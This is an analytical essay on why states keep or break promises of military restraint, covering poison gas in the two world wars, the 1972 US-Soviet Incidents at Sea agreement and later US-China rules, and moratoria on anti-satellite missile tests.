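In 1899, European governments banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread harmful gas, but the ban failed early in the First World War. France used tear gas grenades in August 1914, and that October Germany fired 3,000 shells filled with a chemical irritant, to no effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain and France then used gas too, and soon all sides were firing it in shells.

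Fear of falling behind may have contributed to Germany's use of gas. Scharre and Lamberth note that American newspapers had wrongly reported that a French artillery shell released poison gas, which may have encouraged Germany to hurry. The armies fired 66 million gas shells during the war. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 removed the loophole about projectiles by banning the use of poison gas altogether. Many states reserved the right to use it against an enemy who used it first, so in practice they had promised only not to be the first to use it. They could still stockpile it, and Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas in the Second World War. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan.

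Italy and Japan used gas against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, even though both Italy and Ethiopia had joined the Protocol. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China.

The European armies had several chances to claim that the other side had started a gas war. In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed or injured several Germans. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941, German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the units' superiors decided the evidence was too weak to act on.

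In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas spread through the harbour and over the town. According to Legro, some 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the gas. The Allies censored medical reports, and when they could no longer keep the secret, they prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first. At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot towards the German lines. The Allied commander told the German commander, who accepted the explanation, that it was an accident. The Anzio story comes from the recollection of a British propaganda official, so it is weaker evidence than the military files.

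### Did military habits decide the outcome?

Legro's explanation works best where a service's beliefs did not match its country's needs. Until the late 1930s, the Royal Navy expected Japan to be its main opponent. Japan was very vulnerable to a submarine blockade, and Britain could not afford enough battleships to fight it in the Pacific. Yet the navy saw submarines as a weapon for weak powers and did not seriously consider a blockade. The Royal Air Force had built itself around bombing. Its early chief, Hugh Trenchard, claimed that the "moral effect" of bombing outweighed the physical effect by 20 to 1, apparently without evidence. In 1940, its officers lobbied for raids on Germany, and its intelligence staff reported large effects on German morale that the evidence did not support. Churchill had doubted before the war that bombing civilians could win, but by July 1940 bombers were the means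 he had to strike Germany.

Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it. The German army planned for fast advances, and gas would slow them by burdening its supply lines and leaving many casualties who needed long care.

Legro tested this explanation in seven episodes against three others, which attribute escalation to the confusion of war, to fear that an enemy will strike first, or to a general tendency of armed forces to use every weapon they have. By his scoring, organisational culture fits all seven outcomes and the general tendency to escalate fits three. Confusion and fear of a first strike each fit two, with one episode unclear.

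That score exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because Legro chose the episodes and judged the cultures himself, knowing how each had ended. In one of the seven, a British submarine sank another British submarine by mistake, which broke no promise. The historian Williamson Murray also disputes Legro's reading of the German air force, arguing that it did emphasise strategic bombing. Legro replies that its plans consistently ranked such bombing below defeating enemy aircraft and supporting the army and navy. If Legro is right, this doctrine may explain why Germany held back in the summer of 1940, but it didn't prevent the German air attacks that killed about 40,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941.

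The American order of December 1941 is harder to explain by habit. Legro writes that the interwar American navy, like the British, neglected the submarine despite its potential value against Japan. If habit were decisive, the United States should have been slow to drop the rules, but its navy dropped them within hours, when the strategic advantage was obvious.

Moral aversion does not explain the pattern well either. Public opinion condemned all three ways of fighting, but the limits on submarines and bombing failed. The German government murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust, so its leaders' restraint on the battlefield cannot have come from a moral objection to gas.

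Scharre and Lamberth emphasise the low military value of gas. In 1915, they argue, governments had hoped that it might end the stalemate, but by 1939 they knew from experience that it would not change the course of a war. The biologist Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, adds that armies used gas in only a few of the roughly 200 wars fought after 1918, although aircraft, tanks and submarines became standard equipment. But many of the armies in those wars had no gas. British documents also show that officials saw some value in it. In a 1939 review, they expected chemical troops to be more useful in the next war than in the last, and after tests that winter officers called gas "a potential weapon of great value". In July 1944, British planners thought it might help to break through German lines if the Allied advance stalled.

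These findings fit together if gas was useful mainly to an army whose enemy could not retaliate. Fear of retaliation then explains why Italy and Japan used gas while Britain and Germany did not. This fear also appears in the files. In 1942, the British army chose to ignore strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because a British response might lead Japan to use it in India. When Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would retaliate if Germany used gas on Soviet troops, his chiefs of staff were alarmed that a Soviet report they could not verify could start a chemical war. In February 1945, the German command ordered its units to move gas stocks rather than destroy them, to avoid giving the Allies a pretext. Germany was losing by then, but the Allies could still attack its cities with gas. Some historians think that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the very end and that his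 officers did not carry them out.

The threat of retaliation alone does not explain the restraint on gas, because Britain and Germany could also retaliate against bombing. "No gas" was a clear line, so an army could recognise a breach and explain an isolated one as an accident, whereas the limits on bombing depended on what counted as a defended city or a military target. Military doctrine also affected how much each side expected to gain from a weapon. The Royal Air Force believed that bombing could win the war, so it accepted the prospect of German bombs on London. No major service in either country believed that gas could win the war. Legro's argument is most convincing as an explanation of how governments came to value a weapon as they did.

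In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would benefit Britain, and dismissed moral objections as absurd. The chiefs of staff, led by the air force, advised against it, partly because they did not want gas to replace explosive and incendiary bombs they considered proven. Churchill was not persuaded but gave way, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The officers' objection was practical, but his mention of the clergy suggests that he also saw moral opposition as an obstacle.

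## Incidents at sea: the record of encounters between rival navies

Peacetime encounters between rival navies are documented sooner than wartime decisions about gas or bombing, because captains and pilots report dangerous encounters at once and often photograph them. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for such encounters. Incidents became rarer and stayed rarer when relations turned hostile again. The United States and China have agreed on several similar sets of rules since 1998, with much worse results.

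### Collisions, mock attacks and close passes

The earliest confrontations happened mostly in the air. During the 1950s, American aircraft flew along the Soviet coast, and sometimes over Soviet territory, to locate radars, and Soviet fighters attacked them. American fighters shot down a Soviet passenger plane in July 1953. More than 100 airmen died in this period, according to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, the naval historian David Winkler's account of these encounters. The most dangerous flights became rarer from late 1960, once satellites could do the same work. Neither government had made any commitment by then, so incidents can fall without a norm.

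The Soviet Union began to rebuild its neglected navy after an American submarine fired a ballistic missile from underwater in July 1960. It first sent out spy trawlers, which harassed American aircraft carriers and sometimes collided with other ships. The trawlers were unarmed, which limited how far these encounters could escalate. By the later 1960s, Soviet warships were doing the same. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) lists the usual tactics on both sides: steering straight at another ship to see who would turn away, pushing against its hull, flying low over it, aiming weapons or targeting radar at it, and shining searchlights onto its bridge.

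In 1967, Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer Walker on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan, while the Walker was trying to keep them away from the carrier Hornet. The collisions caused only dents and damaged guardrails. But Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said future guidance to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet Navy, warned of what might happen if warships began shooting whenever they collided. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, thinks the collisions were probably accidental, because many Soviet captains had little experience of manoeuvring at close quarters. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying close to the carrier Essex several times, killing its whole crew.

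The United States proposed talks in 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021) use American diplomatic papers in *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* to argue that the talks advanced only because superpower relations had improved. Fear also played a part. McKinney writes that Soviet officials apparently worried that a rash young officer might start a superpower showdown. Naval staffs then settled the text in two sessions of nine days each. Smith attributes this in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* to the talks' practical nature and low political profile. Gorshkov and John Warner, the American navy secretary, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev.

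### What the 1972 agreement requires and what it leaves out

The agreement applies to warships and military aircraft on and over the high seas. Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the other side's formations, especially when carriers are launching or recovering aircraft. Ships watching a rival must keep far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it. Ships must not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, launch objects towards it or light up its bridge. Pilots must approach cautiously and must not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

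Other provisions help each side understand what the other is doing. Ships in sight of one another use agreed international signals to show their intentions, and ships exercising with submerged submarines must signal that they are doing so. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints go through the naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's embassies, and delegations meet every year to review the agreement. The first review, in 1973, produced a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover attacks on non-military ships.

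The agreement is therefore a confidence-building measure. It does not limit the size of either fleet, its weapons or where it may sail on the high seas. The Soviet Union also wanted fixed minimum distances between the two sides' ships and aircraft, but the United States insisted on general rules of conduct, and the agreement contains no such distances. Pedrozo, a former legal adviser to the American navy, sees the Soviet proposal as an attempt to use safety talks to limit where American ships and aircraft could operate.

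Some of the rules are clearer than others. A crew knows whether it has aimed its guns at a ship, but two captains can honestly disagree about whether one of them stayed "well clear". Schelling's argument about tacit limits implies that the ban on mock attacks should hold up better than the rule on distance, and most later disputes with Russia have indeed been about how close its aircraft came.

The agreement also places almost no limits on the movements of submerged submarines. American and Russian submarines continued to trail each other, and they collided in the Barents Sea in February 1992 and again in March 1993. Relations between the two governments were better then than during most of the Cold War, so good relations alone did not prevent accidents. Any such rules are hard to apply to submarines because a crew trying to stay hidden cannot signal its position.

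### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo gives the most specific figures, writing that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. These figures come from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, so they are at least two steps removed from the reports that crews filed. According to Bogart's review, Winkler's history lists some 250 adversarial encounters, and more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including some with Chinese forces.

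At 40 incidents a year, the American and Soviet navies alone would have passed 300 in less than eight years, so the figures in the two sources must cover different things. The agreement gave crews a new reason to file reports, because their delegation could use them at the next review. The real fall was larger than the figures show if crews reported a greater share of incidents after 1972, and smaller if officers became stricter about what counted as an incident.

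John Lehman, the navy secretary under President Reagan, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from their level in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was expanding the American fleet to confront the Soviet Union and had no obvious reason to overstate the success of an agreement made during a period of eased tension in the early 1970s. In 1983, he had said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review meeting and it stopped. The Soviet side complained about how American fighters joined up with its bombers near American exercises, and the United States changed its procedures, a small concession that the American navy would have had little reason to make without the agreement.

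Détente is the main rival explanation for the decline in incidents, but other things changed too. Winkler attributes the incidents of the 1960s to the Soviet naval build-up and to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets close together, according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, so some encounters would have ended anyway. Soviet captains also gained experience, and new international rules for preventing collisions took effect in 1977.

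Détente ended with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. If it had been the main restraint, incidents should have returned to their old level, but by Lehman's account they did not. Détente made the agreement possible and probably contributed to the initial fall in incidents, but the agreement better explains why the number stayed low. Experience at sea may also have helped.

Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical. Zhang concludes from the American records that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other aims, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". The two fleets did keep following and watching each other. But the agreement was meant to make confrontation safer, so a change in its form would roughly count as success.

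### The agreement under strain

The first serious test came in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Arab-Israeli war. Pedrozo reports that there were no serious incidents and partly credits the agreement. Both governments also had strong reasons to avoid a collision during the crisis, so this case is weaker evidence than the quarrels that followed.

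In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the American landing ship Harlan County, which was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how Admiral Thomas Hayward, head of the American navy, considered postponing the annual review in Moscow, though the Americans did attend. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, had objected that the Soviet Union might respond to a postponement by claiming that the United States had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations.

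They showed their displeasure in smaller ways, by declining lavish entertainment outside the capital. When a Soviet delegation came to Washington in 1981, its tour included a home and garden shop in Virginia, while the 1979 delegation had seen New York and Newport. The review gave each side a way to respond to a breach without abandoning the rules. A mild punishment is enough in the model of cheating and detection only if the rival almost always notices a breach, as rival navies usually do at sea.

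On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island, and the Soviet Navy then interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement. The American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Sylvester Foley, recalled that he told the Soviet side to "cut it out" and "they did". Winkler (2016) reports in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the Soviet delegation was conciliatory at the next review. This is the clearest case of the rules changing conduct, because the harassment stopped after a protest even though relations were terrible.

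In February 1988, two American warships sailed through waters that the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's territorial sea if they do nothing to threaten it. Moscow held that warships needed permission, and two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ones. The agreement did not cover territorial waters, but admirals from both sides discussed the collision at that summer's review. The American delegate, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed with a Soviet complaint that such voyages were needlessly provocative and advised Washington to back off. In September 1989, the Soviet Union accepted that warships could pass without notice or permission. McKinney interprets the outcome as an implicit bargain in which the United States stopped making a show of the right.

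Almost all of this evidence is American. McKinney criticises Winkler's book for using virtually no Russian sources, which leaves open whether Soviet officers thought they were usually in the wrong, or whether they stopped particular practices for reasons the Americans never learned. Officers who negotiated or ran the agreement also had an interest in remembering it as a success.

Encounters with Russia became more dangerous after it seized Crimea in 2014. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea. In February 2017, a Russian attack aircraft flying at more than 500 knots came within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter in the Black Sea. That November, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and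 the drone crashed.

Russia has generally answered complaints by denying that its pilots flew unsafely. Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of its Black Sea Fleet, argued in 2016 that the agreement failed to specify how close aircraft could come. The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests fixed distances may now make sense because radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure. American captains must defend their ships against a show of hostile intent and have only seconds to judge what a low pass means.

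Both responses still acknowledge the rules, and the two navies kept meeting. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records a review in Moscow in July 2018, although Congress had restricted military cooperation with Russia after 2014. Winkler argued in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that the negotiators had designed the agreement for exactly such a time. The record since 2014 suggests that the agreement still provides a way to complain but restrains Russian pilots less than it restrained Soviet crews in the early 1980s.

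### The American and Chinese rules

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up regular talks between the two defence departments on safety at sea but gave crews no rules to follow. In March 2001, a Chinese frigate ordered the American survey ship Bowditch to leave the Yellow Sea. On 1 April, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, and China held its crew for 11 days. Griffiths finds that the 1998 agreement did nothing to prevent or resolve the crisis. The two countries did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September.

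The United States and China later added rules of conduct. In April 2014, about 20 navies around the Pacific, including the American and Chinese navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Like the 1972 agreement, it advises captains to use standard signals and to avoid aiming weapons at other ships. That November, the two countries' defence departments signed a memorandum on safe behaviour in encounters at sea, and extended it to aircraft in 2015.

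| Agreement | Legal force | Rules for crews | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet agreement, 1972 | Binding | Yes | Yearly, between the two navies |
| US-China consultative agreement, 1998 | Binding | No | Yearly, between the two defence departments |
| Code for unplanned encounters, 2014 | Not binding | Yes | No separate US-China review |
| US-China memorandum, 2014 | Not binding | Yes | Yearly, within the 1998 talks |

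The American-Chinese rules after 2015 were close to the American-Soviet ones on paper, but in September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea. According to Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, written after that encounter, the existing understandings are "ambiguous and voluntary" and unlikely to prevent such incidents without a political compromise. ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion* records that another Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one in June 2023.

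In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous decade, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific*. The rate had risen at least fivefold, from fewer than 18 a year to about 90. The Pentagon also counted about 100 such acts against American allies and partners. A week after the Pentagon published these figures, a Chinese fighter flew within 10 feet of an American bomber at night. In *Unprofessional Intercept of US B-52 over South China Sea*, the Pacific Air Forces expressed concern that the pilot did not know how close he had come to a collision.

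One side chose what to count and when to release it, and the total also depends on how many missions American aircraft flew near China. But a fivefold rise is too large to attribute to a change in counting without evidence of one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Ely Ratner, the Pentagon official responsible for the region, called the intercepts a "centralized and concerted campaign" to change lawful American operations. If Ratner was right, the pilots were carrying out a policy rather than ignoring the rules through carelessness.

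In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime talks and other military meetings. The surge in intercepts had begun almost a year earlier, so the cancellation did not cause it, but the two sides lost the forum where they would have discussed the intercepts. In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume military contacts, and American officials then reported far fewer risky intercepts. The written rules had not changed, which suggests that a political decision in Beijing caused the drop.

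In 2026, the Chinese and US militaries held talks under their 1998 agreement in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that the delegations in Shanghai reviewed how both sides had carried out the encounter rules over the past year and agreed on an agenda for 2027. The Chinese announcements give no incident counts, so they cannot show whether behaviour has improved.

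The meetings went ahead during a surge of Chinese military activity in the Western Pacific in October and November. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, judges that the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. The channel stayed open during a tense period, unlike in 2022, but relations between the two presidents were also much better.

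### Why similar rules gave different results

Legal force explains little of the contrast. The 1998 agreement binds both governments but did not prevent the 2001 collision. However, the two countries have never tried binding rules of conduct, so such rules might still work better.

Parity between the navies probably helped in the Soviet case. The agreement gave the Soviet Navy a working relationship with its American counterpart, which the larger Soviet army lacked. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because it set the service apart from the rest of the armed forces. Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China in 2012 partly to avoid granting that status to a navy with no aircraft carriers, when the United States had 11. China now has three carriers and more warships than the United States, but the risky intercepts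 of 2021–23 came after most of that growth. Parity may make an agreement attractive to the weaker navy, but it does not ensure good behaviour.

A shared fear of accidents seems to matter more. Both superpowers had reason to worry that a collision between nuclear-armed fleets could start a war. After a Chinese pilot died in an accident in 2001, Chinese fighters intercepted American aircraft much more safely for about a decade, according to Pedrozo, without any new rules. But the fear does not restrain both sides equally. American aircraft fly close to China far more often than Chinese aircraft fly close to the United States, so safer encounters mainly make American missions easier. If China wants those missions to stop, some risk of collision helps it put pressure on the United States. In terms of the earlier formula, China gains more from breaking the rules than the Soviet Union did.

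The deeper disagreement is over who may be there at all. The Soviet Union sent its own fleet around the world and, like the United States, wanted free navigation. China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls fishing and other resources. The United States holds that other countries may gather intelligence there without permission. Rules for safe encounters cannot settle this dispute, because China objects to the surveillance itself. Pedrozo expected that China might change its position as its navy began to operate farther from home, as the Soviet Union had changed its view of innocent passage. But China's military focus is still the chain of islands from Japan to the Malay Peninsula, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic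 of China* (2025).

Rules for navies also do not restrict civilian vessels. After 2001, the Chinese navy harassed American ships less, but Chinese civilian agencies and private vessels harassed them more. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag the cable of the American surveillance ship Impeccable and then stopped in front of it. An agreement modelled on the 1972 one would not have covered the cargo ships, because the 1972 agreement's protocol protects non-military ships from mock attacks but does not regulate their behaviour.

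Winkler considers the direct channel between the navies and the yearly review essential to the agreement's survival. One reason such contacts work, according to Griffiths, is that sailors share a professional culture that crosses borders. When an airline mislaid the Soviet delegation's luggage at the first review, the American head of delegation, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, falsely told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev took this for candour and spent the visit telling people that he trusted Weinel completely. Griffiths also cites a fishing dispute between Canada and Spain in the mid-1990s, when admirals who knew each other through NATO stayed in almost constant contact. That example shows less about rivals, because the two countries were allies.

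However, events in 1980 weaken the argument for leaving safety to the navies. The head of the American navy considered postponing the review, and the civilian side of the Pentagon, not professional sympathy between officers, kept it on schedule. The Pentagon's lawyer saw that the meeting was most important when the United States had serious complaints to raise.

China's leaders, by contrast, closed their channel in 2022 in retaliation for a politician's visit to Taiwan, which had nothing to do with safety at sea. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) describes the Shanghai meeting as a way to carry out the consensus between the two heads of state. Summits can open such a channel quickly, as they did in 2023, but a channel that depends on them is likely to close in the next dispute over Taiwan, when ships and aircraft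 will be closest together.

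## Test moratoria: anti-satellite missiles and nuclear explosions

Promises not to destroy satellites or explode nuclear bombs in tests are among the easiest to monitor. Captains and pilots can honestly disagree about how close they came to each other, but it is much harder to dispute that a satellite has broken into thousands of pieces or that a nuclear bomb has exploded. States have promised test halts since 1958, and some have lasted for decades. But one of the most important collapsed within three years, so a high chance of detection is not enough to make a halt last.

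### Five destroyed satellites

A direct-ascent missile releases a small guided vehicle that destroys a satellite by colliding with it. The wreckage stays in orbit until drag from the thin upper atmosphere brings it down, which takes weeks or months from an altitude of 250 km but decades from 850 km. The harm a test does therefore depends on both its altitude and the number of pieces it creates.

The table below lists the five satellites that missiles have destroyed. The American debris counts come from the Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The Russian counts come from its *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), which updates the figure of 1,500 pieces that U.S. Space Command announced on the day of the test. The Chinese counts are also from the Secure World Foundation, and the Indian counts are from Panda and Silverstein's *The U.S.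 Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* (2022).

| Date | State | Satellite | Altitude | Trackable pieces | Pieces still in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 1985 | United States | Solwind, a solar observatory | 555 km | 285 | None |
| 11 January 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C, a weather satellite | about 860 km | over 3,500 | over 2,500 (2025) |
| 20 February 2008 | United States | USA 193, a failed spy satellite | 240–270 km | 174 | None |
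| 27 March 2019 | India | Microsat-R, a target satellite | about 280 km | hundreds | 1 (April 2022) |
| 15 November 2021 | Russia | Cosmos 1408, a dead military satellite | 470 km | over 1,800 | about 67 (February 2024) |

The Chinese test left by far the most long-lasting debris. According to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, anti-satellite tests have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. Roughly nine-tenths of the pieces still in orbit come from the Chinese test.

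The next two states to destroy a satellite, the United States and India, did so at low altitude. The American satellite was already falling in 2008, and the United States said it wanted to stop a tank of toxic fuel from reaching the ground, although the foundation lists the event as a test. India said it had chosen a low orbit so that the debris would fall within weeks, which suggests that some expectation about debris existed before anyone made a pledge. Russia then destroyed a satellite at 470 km, not far above the International Space Station, whose crew of seven sheltered in their capsules. In June 2022 the station had to dodge debris from that test.

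Militaries also rarely test these weapons by destroying a satellite. Arms Control Association's *Breaking the Impasse Over Security in Space* counts 80 anti-satellite tests since 1959. Only four of the 24 tests in the 17 years from 2005 destroyed a satellite. In the 1960s, the United States kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles ready on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and tested them by flying them within about 8 km of old rocket bodies, close enough for the warhead to have destroyed the target. A modern missile has to hit its target, so a near miss proves less, but militaries can practise by hitting ballistic missiles, whose fragments fall back to Earth.

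### The first halt, 1983–88

From 1968 to 1982, the Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon, a satellite that manoeuvred close to its target and exploded. Ford (2020), in *Arms Control in Outer Space*, quotes a letter of November 1977 in which President Jimmy Carter told Leonid Brezhnev that the United States had "voluntarily foregone" such a weapon. This was true only of weapons placed in orbit. The United States had retired its nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles two years earlier and was starting work on a small missile that an F-15 fighter would launch at satellites.

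In August 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov announced that his country would not put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other countries, including the United States, also refrained. The Soviet Union had last tested such a weapon 14 months earlier. Moscow gave up little by making the promise at that stage, because a mutual halt would have preserved its lead. The Soviet weapon had already been through a long series of tests, whereas the American missile did not fly until January 1984.

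The United States did not accept the offer. On 13 September 1985, an F-15 fired the missile that destroyed Solwind. Soviet officials had warned shortly before that such a test would release them from their promise, but the Soviet Union did not resume testing. Congress then passed the law described earlier, which barred tests of the missile against objects in space unless the Soviet Union ran a test of its own. The law gave Moscow a strong reason not to test, because a single Soviet test would end the American halt.

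The Air Force worked around the ban by firing the missile twice more, in August and September 1986, at a star, which let engineers check the heat-seeking sensor without a target in orbit. The law also did not cover missile defence research, and in September 1986 the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, made two of its own spacecraft collide in orbit. Still, the Air Force had planned to deploy 112 of the F-15 missiles and received only 15. The Reagan administration cancelled the programme in 1988 for what the Secure World Foundation calls a mix of budgetary, technical and political reasons.

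This is the best evidence that a halt in anti-satellite testing constrained anyone, because the Air Force wanted the missile and the president fought the restriction. But the American halt was required by law, and the voluntary Soviet promise mattered mainly because the law was conditional on it.

It is harder to say how far the promise restrained the Soviet Union. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, describes other Soviet projects, including a manoeuvrable interceptor and an orbital laser platform. A mock-up of the laser platform fell into the Pacific during its launch in 1987. Soviet factories also built at least six fighters to carry a missile much like the American one. A former test pilot has said that several of these missiles were fired at a target but made to miss and self-destruct so that the Americans would not notice. The Secure World Foundation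 considers it unclear whether these tests took place. If they did, they would have complied with the letter of Andropov's promise, which concerned weapons placed in space.

Both superpowers largely stopped testing at the end of the Cold War, and the pause lasted about a decade. The Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had little money for such weapons, so the promise not to test explains little of the pause.

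### The pledge of April 2022

On 18 April 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American pledge "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing", which the United States wants to become an international norm (White House, *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space*, 2022).

The pledge covers only destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Panda and Silverstein point out that the United States may still fire a missile at an imaginary satellite. Russia made 11 known or suspected flights of its Nudol anti-satellite missile between 2014 and 2021, and only the last destroyed anything, so the same pledge would have allowed the other ten. The pledge does not cover lasers, jammers or weapons already in orbit. The United States also continues to test missile defence interceptors.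 It modified the software of three of them for the 2008 strike, and no rival can check whether it has since modified more.

This narrowness made the pledge possible. According to *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Kimball, 2022), Washington had long avoided binding limits on anti-satellite weapons partly because they might restrict its missile defences. Ford, who ran arms control policy at the State Department when he wrote his paper, also argued that nobody can define a space weapon. Debris from a test does not raise that problem, and the State Department described the pledge as "verifiable and attributable by many parties".

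Nine countries followed the United States in making the pledge within about seven months. Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022) lists Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France. The Lowy Institute counted about three dozen followers in October 2026, no more than in early 2025, so growth seems to have stalled. Of the four states that have destroyed satellites, only the United States has made the pledge.

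*Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), a UN General Assembly resolution of 7 December, asked all states to commit to not conducting such tests and called the commitment "an urgent, initial measure". Nine states abstained, including India, and nine voted against. Via Satellite (2022) lists the opponents as Russia, China, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some states at UN talks in July 2026 objected that a test ban would still let countries develop, deploy and use the weapons, and would not cover weapons based in space.

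Russia prefers its own pledge, made in 2004, not to be the first to place weapons in outer space. The Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023) counts 37 countries with the same pledge as of October 2025, almost as many as have joined the American one. But outsiders can hardly check whether a country is keeping this pledge. In 2017, a Russian satellite that Russia had described as an inspector released a smaller one, which then launched an object at about 250 km per hour. Ford called the object a projectile and accused Russia of having already put weapons in space. Observers on the ground could follow the object's path but not establish its purpose, whereas they would have no such doubt if a missile had destroyed a satellite.

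### Did the pledge constrain anyone?

The case that it did rests partly on the visibility of tests and the harm that debris does to the tester's own satellites, as described earlier. The American pledge has also survived a change of government, although officials in the second Trump administration object strongly to limits on space weapons. They could have dropped the pledge without asking Congress, which suggests that they don't consider it a burden.

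However, they may have kept it because it required them to give up so little. In July 2021, four months before the Russian test and nine months before the pledge, the Defense Department had made limiting long-lived debris one of its rules for operations in space. The United States had also shown that its interceptors could hit a satellite. Panda and Silverstein thought in 2022 that other weapons would be more useful if Washington wanted new ways to attack satellites, because a missile strike escalates a conflict and cannot be undone.

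American support for the pledge has also become quieter. In July 2026, the American delegate to the UN talks listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and according to the Lowy Institute, none mentioned the pledge. Two members of Congress, Dianne Feinstein and Ted Lieu, had introduced resolutions supporting the UN vote in December 2022, but these lapsed when that Congress ended.

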